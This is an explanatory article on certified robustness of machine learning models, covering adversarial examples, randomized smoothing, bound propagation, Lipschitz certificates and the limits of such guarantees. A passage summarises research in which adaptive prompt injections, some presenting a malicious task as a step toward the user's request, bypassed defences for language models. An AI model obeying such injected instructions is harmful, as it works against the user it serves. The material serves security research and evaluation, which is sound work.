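# Over-reliance on certified robustness guarantees, and layered defence of machine learning systems

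## Adversarial inputs, certificates and layered defence

Someone can make a neural network, or many other kinds of learned model, give a wrong output by deliberately altering an input, often too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning research that tries to prove, rather than only test, that a model withstands this kind of manipulation. Its basic result is a certificate, which is a proof that no change to a particular input within a stated limit alters the model's output. A certificate covers only the model, but a deployed system usually has other protections, such as input filters, limits on who may use it and people who review its decisions. Defence in depth is security engineers' term for using several protective layers so that one can fail without the whole system failing.

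### Adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, then added a faint pattern that moved each colour value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints them and reports that the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

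Goodfellow and his co-authors computed the pattern, though it looks like static. Training a network uses a cost function J, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of J with respect to the image shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the error. Their "fast gradient sign method" shifts all the colour values at once, each in the direction that increases the error. The change is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where ε is the size of the step.

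Such a small step can matter because the effects of changing many input values can add up. In the simplest case, a model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If the change to each value has the same sign as its weight, every change raises the total, which grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01, a step of ε = 0.007 raises the total by about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift it by about 0.03, because its effects mostly cancel out. A model can therefore handle grainy photographs well and still fail on a change designed to mislead it.

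Adversarial examples made for one model can also work against others. Goodfellow and colleagues note that networks with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example.

### Threat models and norms

Whether a model is secure depends on what an attacker can change, knows and wants. A threat model states these assumptions. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), sets out the threat model that most work on certificates assumes. The attacker alters an input when the model is already in use, changing it by at most a fixed amount ε. The attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters (the "white-box" setting) and wants the model to give any wrong label. The assumption of full knowledge is deliberately pessimistic, since a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less.

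That limit needs a way of measuring change, and the usual choice is an ℓp norm, one of a family of such measures. Two of them matter most. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance: square each change, add up the squares, take the square root. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. Consider an image of only three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255, and three ways of altering it:

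| Change to the three pixels | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| +3, −4, 0 | 5 | 4 |
| +4, +4, +4 | 6.9 | 4 |
| 0, 0, +6 | 6 | 6 |

An ℓ∞ limit of 4 permits the first two changes but not the third, while an ℓ2 limit of 6 permits the first and third but not the second. Each limit permits a change that the other rules out, so a proof for one does not automatically cover the other.

The gap is wider in real images because they have so many coordinates. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) explains that, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The panda pattern changes every value by about one step. Its ℓ∞ size is only 0.004, but its ℓ2 size over 150,528 values is about 1.5, so a certificate for ℓ2 changes up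 to 1.0 would not cover it.

### Why tested defences kept failing

The first defence, adversarial training, is still in use. It adds adversarial examples to a model's training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this for a network that classifies handwritten digits, its error rate on images altered by their method fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But that figure covers only one attack, and testing a defence only against known attacks does not show how well it would withstand new ones.

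A defence can score well against known attacks and still fail against new ones. Defensive distillation, a method of retraining a network, cut the success rate of the attacks then current from 95% to 0.5%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), then introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

Often the defence had blocked the attacker's search without removing the adversarial examples. Most attacks search by following the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, for instance by passing the image through a step with no well-defined slope. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. One of their techniques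 runs the image through the defence as usual but substitutes a smooth function for the troublesome step when computing the gradient. If that step changes the image only slightly, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged.

This is an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. After 2018 researchers widely accepted that they had to test against such attacks, yet the results did not improve much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive tests. Many designers had reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker has to find only one way in, while a defender has to show that there is none.

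The pattern has persisted with language models. One of the main threats to them is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for someone else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences against prompt injections and against users' own attempts to get forbidden answers. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported rates near zero. One of the twelve defences reminds the model of the user's request by repeating it after the untrusted text. Standard attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search raised that to over 95%, with injections that presented the malicious task as a necessary first step towards the user's own.

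Measurements from 2026 show the same gap, though a narrower one. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested PIGuard, a filter that stopped every attack in a fixed set. Adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time with GPT-4o-mini behind the filter, but only 4.6% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the highest attack success rate against each defence on one small model. Averaged across defences, this rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and also ran a contest with over 500 human participants, which may partly explain why they found a wider gap.

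### The turn to proofs

Attackers had broken so many image defences that researchers wanted a different kind of evidence. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked, "Can we somehow end this arms race?" They looked for defences that hold against every attack within a class, including attacks not yet invented. Wong and Kolter (2017) had the same aim in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. They noted that attackers had broken many of the defences at a recent conference before peer review ended, and that a single successful attack could be extremely damaging in high-stakes uses.

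Both groups worked with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and with changes of at most 0.1 to each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network and proved that no such change could push its error on the test images above 35%. Wong and Kolter used a method that allowed deeper networks and lowered the bound to 5.8%. These were toy problems, but two years later Cohen and colleagues produced certificates for ImageNet photographs by randomized smoothing, in which a model classifies many noisy copies of an input and the most common answer is used.

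Testing a model with attacks gives an upper bound on its robustness, and a proof gives a lower bound. Suppose the best known attack fools a model on 30 of 100 test images, and a proof covers 50 of the images. The model is then robust on between 50 and 70 of them. A stronger attack may lower the upper bound, but no future attack within the same threat model can bring the number below 50.

### Definitions

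Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, give the property that a certificate proves its standard form. Let F be a classifier, x an input and ε a limit on change under some ℓp norm. Then F is *locally robust* at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, F(x′) = F(x).

A classifier is locally robust at x if every input within distance ε of x gets the same label as x. This property is specific to each input, so a model can be locally robust at one photograph and not at another. The definition doesn't require the label to be correct, so a classifier that labels every input "cat" is locally robust everywhere.

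A certifier is a procedure that takes a model and an input and either issues a certificate or does not. The certificate covers every change to the input up to a size called the *certified radius*. This radius can be much smaller than the smallest change that alters the label, because the certifier may be unable to prove that the label stays the same under larger changes, even when it does.

A certifier is *sound* if everything it certifies is true. Some methods are always sound, while others, such as randomized smoothing, are sound with high probability. Cohen and colleagues ran randomized smoothing so that the chance of issuing a false certificate for a given input was at most 0.1%. A certifier is *complete* if it declines to certify only when an adversarial example exists within the limit. An incomplete certifier may also decline because its proof method is too weak. Complete certification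 is NP-complete, so in practice the computing time can grow very rapidly with network size, and certifiers for large models are therefore incomplete.

Researchers compare certified models by their *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Requiring both conditions keeps the "cat" classifier from earning a perfect score. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet models labelled 67% of its test images correctly, but its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 49%, so 18% of the images were labelled correctly without a certificate at that radius. Their models tuned for larger changes had certified accuracies of 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0.

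Certified accuracy can only be measured on test images whose correct labels are known. A system in use has no such labels, but it can still run the certifier on each new input and refuse to answer when it gets no certificate, which is called *abstention*. Randomized smoothing has a version that takes less computation and abstains when the vote among the noisy copies is too close to identify a clear winner. In one of Cohen's ImageNet experiments, the system abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies per image and on 1% with 10,000. Someone has to decide how to handle each abstention, whether with a second model, a human reviewer or a safe default.

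### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

People who manage serious risks in other fields rarely depend on a single barrier. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each stop only some infections, but together they stop many more. An operator, the person or organisation that runs a deployed system and decides on its protections, can layer defences around a model in the same way: checks on who may send inputs, a filter for suspicious inputs, the model itself, monitoring of its outputs, and limits on what those outputs can trigger.

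The usual image for layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when they all line up. Some holes come from errors by people on the front line. Reason called these errors active failures and distinguished them from latent failures, such as flawed design or poor management decisions, according to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks*. A decision to leave out a layer would be a latent failure.

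Reason devised the Swiss cheese model to explain accidents, and it fits attacks less well because an attacker searches for the place where the holes line up. If the layers failed independently, the share of attacks that pass all of them would be the product of the shares that pass each one, but only measurement can support that assumption.

A certified model comes with a proof, while the other layers of defence come with test results. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that someone who is confident that a model is certifiably robust may see no need for any other security measure. The proof would still be valid, but it would cover only the threat model it was written for, and an attacker who rotated an image instead of adjusting its pixels within the certified limit could meet no further obstacle. Safety researchers use the word complacency for reduced checking or protection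 caused by trust in a safeguard. The fear is that a guarantee will lead to more complacency than an ordinary defence would.

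## How a robustness certificate is computed

How far an operator can rely on a certificate depends partly on the method that produced it. Besides randomized smoothing, the two main families of methods are bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates. Bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, how far a change to the input can move the values inside a network. Lipschitz certificates use a limit on how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input. The methods differ in how certain their results are, which models they can handle and how much computing they need.

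### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier f, the base classifier, into a new classifier g. The new classifier g gives an input x the label that f would give most often across many copies of x, each with fresh random noise added. The noise shifts each pixel value independently by an amount drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The certificate covers g, not f, so the operator has to deploy g.

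Nobody can compute the vote of f over all possible noise exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Make a small number of noisy copies of the input (they used 100), run f on each, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Make a much larger number n of fresh noisy copies (they used 100,000) and count how often f gives the candidate label.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound p_A on the candidate's true share of the vote. The bound is too high with probability at most α.
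4. If p_A is one half or less, abstain.
5. Otherwise return the candidate label with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.64 for p = 0.95 and 2.33 for p = 0.99, and it rises without limit as p approaches 1. The second step needs fresh copies because the label with the most votes in the first count may have led partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its lead.

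The formula comes from a worst-case argument. When an attacker adds a change δ to the input, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. All the defender knows about f is that it gives the top label to at least a share p_A of the original cloud, so the proof has to assume whichever f would lose the most votes when the cloud moves. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests, this worst f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Along the direction of δ, the cloud is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a share p_A of it lies on the near side of the boundary, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x. After the move, the top label's share of the vote is

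Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In other words, the label holds until the centre of the cloud crosses the boundary. Any other f with the same vote does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

Take σ = 0.5, n = 1,000 and α = 0.001. Suppose all 1,000 copies get the same label. The true share could still be a little below 1: with a share of 0.9931, a run of 1,000 identical votes would turn up once in 1,000 attempts, since 0.001^(1/1000) ≈ 0.9931. So p_A is 0.9931, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.46 and R is about 1.23. No input can get a larger radius with these settings, however robust the model is around it. Ten dissenting votes reduce the radius by a fifth:

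| Votes for the top label, out of 1,000 | Lower bound p_A | Certified radius R |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 990 | 0.976 | 0.99 |
| 900 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| 549 or fewer | 0.5 or less | none (abstains) |

Part of that reduction comes from the small sample. If 99% were known to be the true share, the radius would be 1.16 instead of 0.99. With a unanimous vote, using 100,000 copies raises the largest possible radius only from 1.23 to about 1.91, and takes a hundred times as much computing.

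Adding more noise also gives larger radii, since R is proportional to σ, but it hides the content of the image. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet models labelled 67% of images correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. The theorem holds for any base classifier f, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when f has trained only on clean images. Developers therefore usually train f on noisy images first, which takes more computation and can lower accuracy on clean ones.

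The formula above treats all the other labels as one. A more general version uses an upper bound p_B on the runner-up label's share: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). It can certify an input even when no label has a majority. If the top two labels have true shares of 45% and 20% and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.18, whereas the simpler formula gives no certificate.

The statistics are harder to get right, though, because several estimates now have to hold at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) report in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that some earlier work divided the permitted failure probability α incorrectly among these estimates, so a certificate could fail more often than its stated α. The mistake was in the sampling step and did not affect the theorem. They give a counterexample to splitting α in two, and show that dividing it by the number of labels is safe.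 With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, that division makes the bounds very cautious, so they group the unlikely labels together and divide α among far fewer groups.

### Propagating bounds through a network

Randomized smoothing only requires running the model. Bound propagation also requires the model's weights, but it can give a proof that doesn't depend on chance. The example below applies bound propagation to a network small enough to work through by hand.

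The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons. Each neuron uses the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.25

The network chooses class A if y is positive and class B otherwise. For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 0 and y is 1.75, so the answer is A. Can an attacker change the answer by moving each coordinate by up to 0.5?

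Interval bound propagation replaces every number with a range. Each input lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Their sum lies between 1 and 3, and so does h₁. Their difference lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The lower bound on y is therefore 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25, which is below zero, so the method issues no certificate.

The method is too conservative here. h₁ can be as low as 1 only when both inputs are 0.5, but then h₂ is 0, not 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two neurons sharing the same inputs, and in a deep network the resulting slack builds up from layer to layer.

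Linear relaxation keeps track of the connection by bounding each neuron with a formula in the inputs. The sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative here, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The other neuron has a bend in its range. But between −1 and 1, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting both into the formula for y gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − 0.25 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.75.

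The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.5, where it equals 0.25. So y is always positive, and the input is certified.

Some slack remains, because the straight line lies above the true curve. A verifier can remove it by "branch and bound", which splits the problem at the bend. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂ − 0.25. If x₁ is at most x₂, then y = x₁ + x₂ − 0.25. In both cases the minimum is 0.75, which is the exact answer. The three methods also certify different amounts of change:

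| Method | Guaranteed minimum of y for changes up to 0.5 | Certifies all changes smaller than |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.25 | 0.4375 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.25 | 0.583 |
| Branch and bound | 0.75 | 0.875 |

One bend made two cases, and k bends can make up to 2ᵏ, which is why exact verification can take so long. Developers of certified models often make verification easier by training networks to have tight bounds. However, Cohen and colleagues cite a finding that networks trained by one such method end up with many weights at exactly zero, which leaves them less able to fit difficult data.

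Verification tools compete every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). It began in 2020 and held its seventh edition in Lisbon in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The organisers run every tool on standard hardware, with a time limit for each problem. In 2025, a tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong result.

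α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors, won the 2025 edition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give its score as 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, against 1,430.2 for NeuralSAT and 1,228.4 for PyRAT. It proved 1,493 properties in the main track and found counterexamples to 1,082 others. Part of its strength is that it does not settle for a fixed straight line at each bend: it adjusts the lines by gradient search until the final bound is as tight as it can make it.

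The verifiers can be wrong. The organisers recorded five results from NeuralSAT and two from CORA, another competitor, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which placed seventh, had 55, but it samples inputs, and its developer describes its "safe" verdicts as unsound. To catch such errors, the competition includes networks built from logic puzzles with known answers.

The problems also show how far exact methods are from handling the largest models. One long-standing set uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in 2025 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind today's language models, had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. They labelled only about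 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

### Lipschitz bounds and the output margin

A function has a Lipschitz bound K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. For a classifier that decides by the sign of a score f(x), such a bound gives a certificate at once. The score has to move by |f(x)| to reach zero, so no change smaller than

R = |f(x)| / K

can alter the label. With more than two classes, the certifier compares the winner with each rival and takes the smallest radius.

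The small network above has a score of 1.75 at the input (1, 1). Its first layer can stretch an ℓ2 distance by at most √2, ReLU does not stretch distances, and the output layer adds another factor of √2. Multiplying the factors gives K = 2, so R = 0.875. That happens to be the exact distance to the nearest change of label, which occurs when x₂ falls to 0.125. (This is an ℓ2 radius, whereas the interval example used ℓ∞.)

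The product is usually much less accurate. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true bound is 1. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives 4, which shrinks the certified radius to a quarter of its correct size. Over dozens of layers, this error can make certificates useless. Delattre and colleagues note that finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so calculating it directly is impractical for large networks.

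The alternative is to build the network so that the simple product is accurate. The first layer of the small network stretches every direction equally, which is why its bound was exact. Orthogonal matrices rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them, so each layer has a bound of exactly 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on such layers. After training, computing a certificate takes a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output.

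Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow, and most of these networks stayed small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) introduced a faster method. An ordinary training step would leave an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so they apply each update as a small rotation, compute it with a short approximation, and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring parts of an image, with an operation that shifts some of the values sideways or up and down. They trained models of up to two billion parameters this way, and certified accuracy was still rising with size.

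A smoothing certificate can also be derived as a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues point to a later proof that, for a smoothed classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ. Dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(p_A) by that bound gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the same radius as before. Adding noise therefore gives almost any model a known Lipschitz bound without rebuilding it.

### Guarantees, costs and current accuracy

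The choice between methods is mostly a choice of what to give up:

| Method | Strength of the guarantee | Models it handles | Computing per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9% | Almost any classifier that copes with noise | Typically 10,000 to 100,000 forward passes |
| Interval bounds | Certain | Networks with known weights, usually trained for tight bounds | About two forward passes |
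| Linear relaxation with branch and bound | Certain | Small or simple networks with known weights | From seconds to days, sometimes with no result |
| Lipschitz bound | Certain | Networks built to have a small bound | One forward pass |

"Certain" here assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. The failure probability in smoothing is usually too small to matter much for one decision, though it adds up when data passes through a chain of certified models.

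The main obstacle for smoothing is the amount of computation it requires. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a single graphics card. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying 50,000 images at that rate takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Cullen and colleagues point out that the noisy copies are independent of one another, so an operator can spread them over many processors. That shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. A prediction without a radius is much faster, and took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

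LipNeXt has the best recent results among deterministic ℓ2 certificates. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Hu and colleagues' largest LipNeXt model labels 92.7% of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. At the smallest radius, about 0.14, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps. Hu and colleagues reached these figures by adding artificial images to the training data.

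ImageNet is much harder. A LipNeXt model with two billion parameters labels 57.0% of the images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255. A second one, tuned for larger changes, labels 41.0% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 22.4% at radius 1.0. The best earlier Lipschitz model in the comparison reached 14.2% at that radius.

Smoothing still does better on ImageNet if the operator accepts the extra computation and a small chance of error. Cohen and colleagues' 37% at radius 1.0, from 2019, is well above LipNeXt's 22.4%. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a certified accuracy of 56% at radius 0.14 for smoothing with 2,000 copies per image. That result allows a higher failure rate than Cohen and colleagues did, so the comparison with LipNeXt's 41.2% is only rough.

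### Predicting a radius instead of computing it

A network can perhaps learn to predict how a vote on noisy copies of an image would turn out. Several methods from 2026 use this kind of shortcut to avoid most of the sampling.

Lin and colleagues approximate the vote with a formula. They treat the network as linear close to the input, work out how noise would spread its output scores, and approximate that spread with a standard distribution that is quick to sample. On two small devices, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, their method was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. They give a theoretical justification for the certificate, but drawing more samples from the replacement distribution reduces only the sampling error, not any mismatch between that distribution and the network's real vote.

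Park and colleagues run ordinary smoothing on the training images, then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the resulting vote shares from the clean images. Its predictions will sometimes be too high, so they compare them with the full vote on a separate set of calibration images and choose a correction δ large enough to cover most of the overestimates. For a new image with a predicted top share q, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). If q is 0.98, δ is 0.03 and σ is 0.25, the correction reduces the radius from 0.51 to 0.41.

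The surrogate uses one forward pass where smoothing used 10,000, and it loses little accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it correctly classified and certified 70.3% of test images at some positive radius, against 70.9% for smoothing. After 50,000 to 100,000 images, the computation saved exceeds the computation spent on preparation. But in these main tests Park and colleagues set the total permitted failure rate at 25% for both methods, whereas Cohen and colleagues usually set it at 0.1%. Park and colleagues also tested the surrogate at stricter settings, down to 1%.

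The failure rate also means something different for the surrogate. In ordinary smoothing, the 0.1% applies to each input separately, and the only source of error is unlucky noise, so repeating the calculation with fresh noise will probably expose a false certificate. The surrogate's failure rate is an average over the images it may receive. If the surrogate overestimates the vote for a particular image, it will do so every time, and the certificate will still be false when the calculation is repeated.

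The average also depends on new images resembling the calibration images. Park and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest monitoring or recalibration when the inputs change. This assumption is awkward for a security measure because an attacker alters inputs to make them unlike ordinary ones.

Zargarbashi and colleagues address that problem with a proxy certificate, a test that takes little compute, such as checking whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that false approvals, where the test accepts an input whose label an attacker has changed, stay below a chosen share α of all inputs. One version of the method reuses the smoothing formula to allow for the attacker. With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the error rate on noisy calibration images has to be below about 2.7%, because an attack within that radius could raise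 a 2.7% error rate to at most 5%. The images have to resemble the calibration set only before any attack.

In their ImageNet test at these settings, smoothing certified 70% of images, using 1,950 forward passes per image for the certificate, while the proxy certified 56% using one. Both also needed 50 passes to choose the label, so the proxy was about 39 times as fast overall. A more cautious variant, which runs full smoothing whenever the proxy rejects an image, certified 72% but was only 2.4 times as fast as smoothing alone.

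Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their guarantee holds on average, not for any particular input, class or group. Over 10,000 images, a 5% limit allows an average of 500 false approvals, and they could all fall on the same kind of image, such as stop signs in a system that reads road signs. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can't choose the starting image. An attacker who can choose it can look for images on which the proxy is wrong.

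## What a certificate covers and what it leaves out

A fully computed certificate avoids the uncertainty of a predicted radius, but it proves only that a label stays the same, not that it is right. Cullen and colleagues state this as their Theorem 1. A certificate of size ε at an input x may belong to a correct or an incorrect label, so its existence gives no information about whether someone has attacked x.

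The classifier in their example ignores its input, as does the one that labels everything "cat". It always gives the same label 75% of the vote, so under the smoothing formula with σ = 0.5, every input gets a true but useless certificate with a radius of about 0.34.

Accurate classifiers have the same problem in a milder form. Cullen and colleagues point out that the certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently, though researchers often describe it as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the certified input is a clean photograph that the model labels correctly, that neighbour may be an adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the input, the neighbour may be the clean original or an adversarial example for a third class. Researchers can overlook the difference because, unlike an operator, they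 know the true labels of the images they certify.

Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this one. They show that if a model answers only when its certifier succeeds, no input it answers is an adversarial example. The two theorems differ in what they assume about the attacker. Suppose the certifier checks a radius of 0.5, and the attacker can move an input by at most 0.5. If a live input gets a certificate, the model gives the same label to everything within 0.5 of it, including the unaltered original, so the attack hasn't changed the label. But an attacker who moves the input by 2.0 can push it well inside the region of a wrong label, where it gets a valid certificate. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers who keep to the limit, but an operator who never sees the original can't check whether the attacker did. Even when the guarantee applies, the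 certified label is wrong if the model mislabels the original.

A missing certificate is hard to interpret too. Cullen and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable, actionable information that a certifier currently provides, but Mangal and colleagues note that a failed check guarantees nothing, since the certifier may be incomplete. Attackers can also deliberately make the check fail so that the model stops answering.

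### Three meanings of "certified"

"Certified" can refer to how developers trained a model, how it scored on a test set, or a check that runs on each live input. Mangal and colleagues separate these uses, and each lets an operator draw a different conclusion about inputs the model has not yet received.

Certified training builds a certifier, or an approximation of one, into the training objective. This alone guarantees nothing about any input, but it makes the finished model easier to certify. Mangal and colleagues report that without it, certifying a fairly small image network could take five minutes per image and still give a result for no more than 80% of the images.

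The test-set score is called certified accuracy. Mangal and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy under any attack within ε cannot fall below its certified accuracy on unattacked inputs. The proof assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones, that inputs from different classes lie at least 2ε apart, and that no change within ε alters the true label. Sampling error also matters, because researchers who use smoothing typically certify only 500 of ImageNet's validation images, or 1%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a score of 49% on 500 images shows with 95% confidence only that the true certified accuracy is at least about 43.5%. The score is also an average, so it tells the operator on roughly what share of future inputs the model will withstand attack, but not on which ones.

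Some certifiers can produce only this kind of score. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defence for models that assign several labels to an image, uses its certification procedure only for evaluation because the procedure requires the true label as an input. A product built on such a defence could have a high certified score but never issue a certificate once deployed.

A check run during deployment either certifies each new input or makes the system abstain. Its certificates are valid wherever the input came from, though the predicted label may still be wrong.

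The difference matters most when conditions change after testing. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tested smoothed models on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects. It measured the average certified radius, counting a wrongly labelled image as zero. Changes in brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow reduced the radius much more than random noise and image compression did. At the strongest level of these changes, the average radius fell by up to 54%. Models with ordinary, uncertified defences remained accurate on the same images, so the images were not simply too hard. A likely reason is that smoothed models train on noise that varies from pixel to pixel, while fog changes large areas together.

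*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) reports a similar loss on coloured digits. A digit's colour helped predict its label in training, but that relationship changed in the test. Both accuracy and the average radius dropped sharply.

After such a shift, the operator can no longer rely on the test-set bound, because the new inputs don't come from the tested distribution. Each live certificate remains valid, but the radii shrink and more of them certify wrong labels. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) addresses part of this problem with a separate type of guarantee, a lower bound on accuracy when the whole distribution moves by a limited distance. Someone has to define that distance by a formula in advance, which is feasible for some simple image transformations but remains an open problem for weather.

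### When the attacker uses a different norm

A certificate for one norm gives some protection under another, and Cullen and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows how much. Take an ℓp certificate with radius r_p, for inputs with d values. An attacker who measures change by the ℓq norm may find adversarial examples of any size

r_q > min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r_p.

If q is smaller than p, the factor is 1, and the certificate still covers every attack smaller than r_p. If q is larger than p, the factor shrinks as the number of input values, d, grows. For an ℓ2 certificate and an ℓ∞ attacker, it is 1/√d.

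For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. If the image has an ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 1.23, the most that smoothing could certify with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 copies, then the largest equal change to every value that it covers is 1.23/388, or about 0.0032. This is about 0.8 of one brightness level out of 255. Raising every value by one whole level has an ℓ2 length of 388/255, or about 1.52, which lies outside the certificate, although nobody would see the difference. The certificate does cover a one-level change to about 98,000 of the values.

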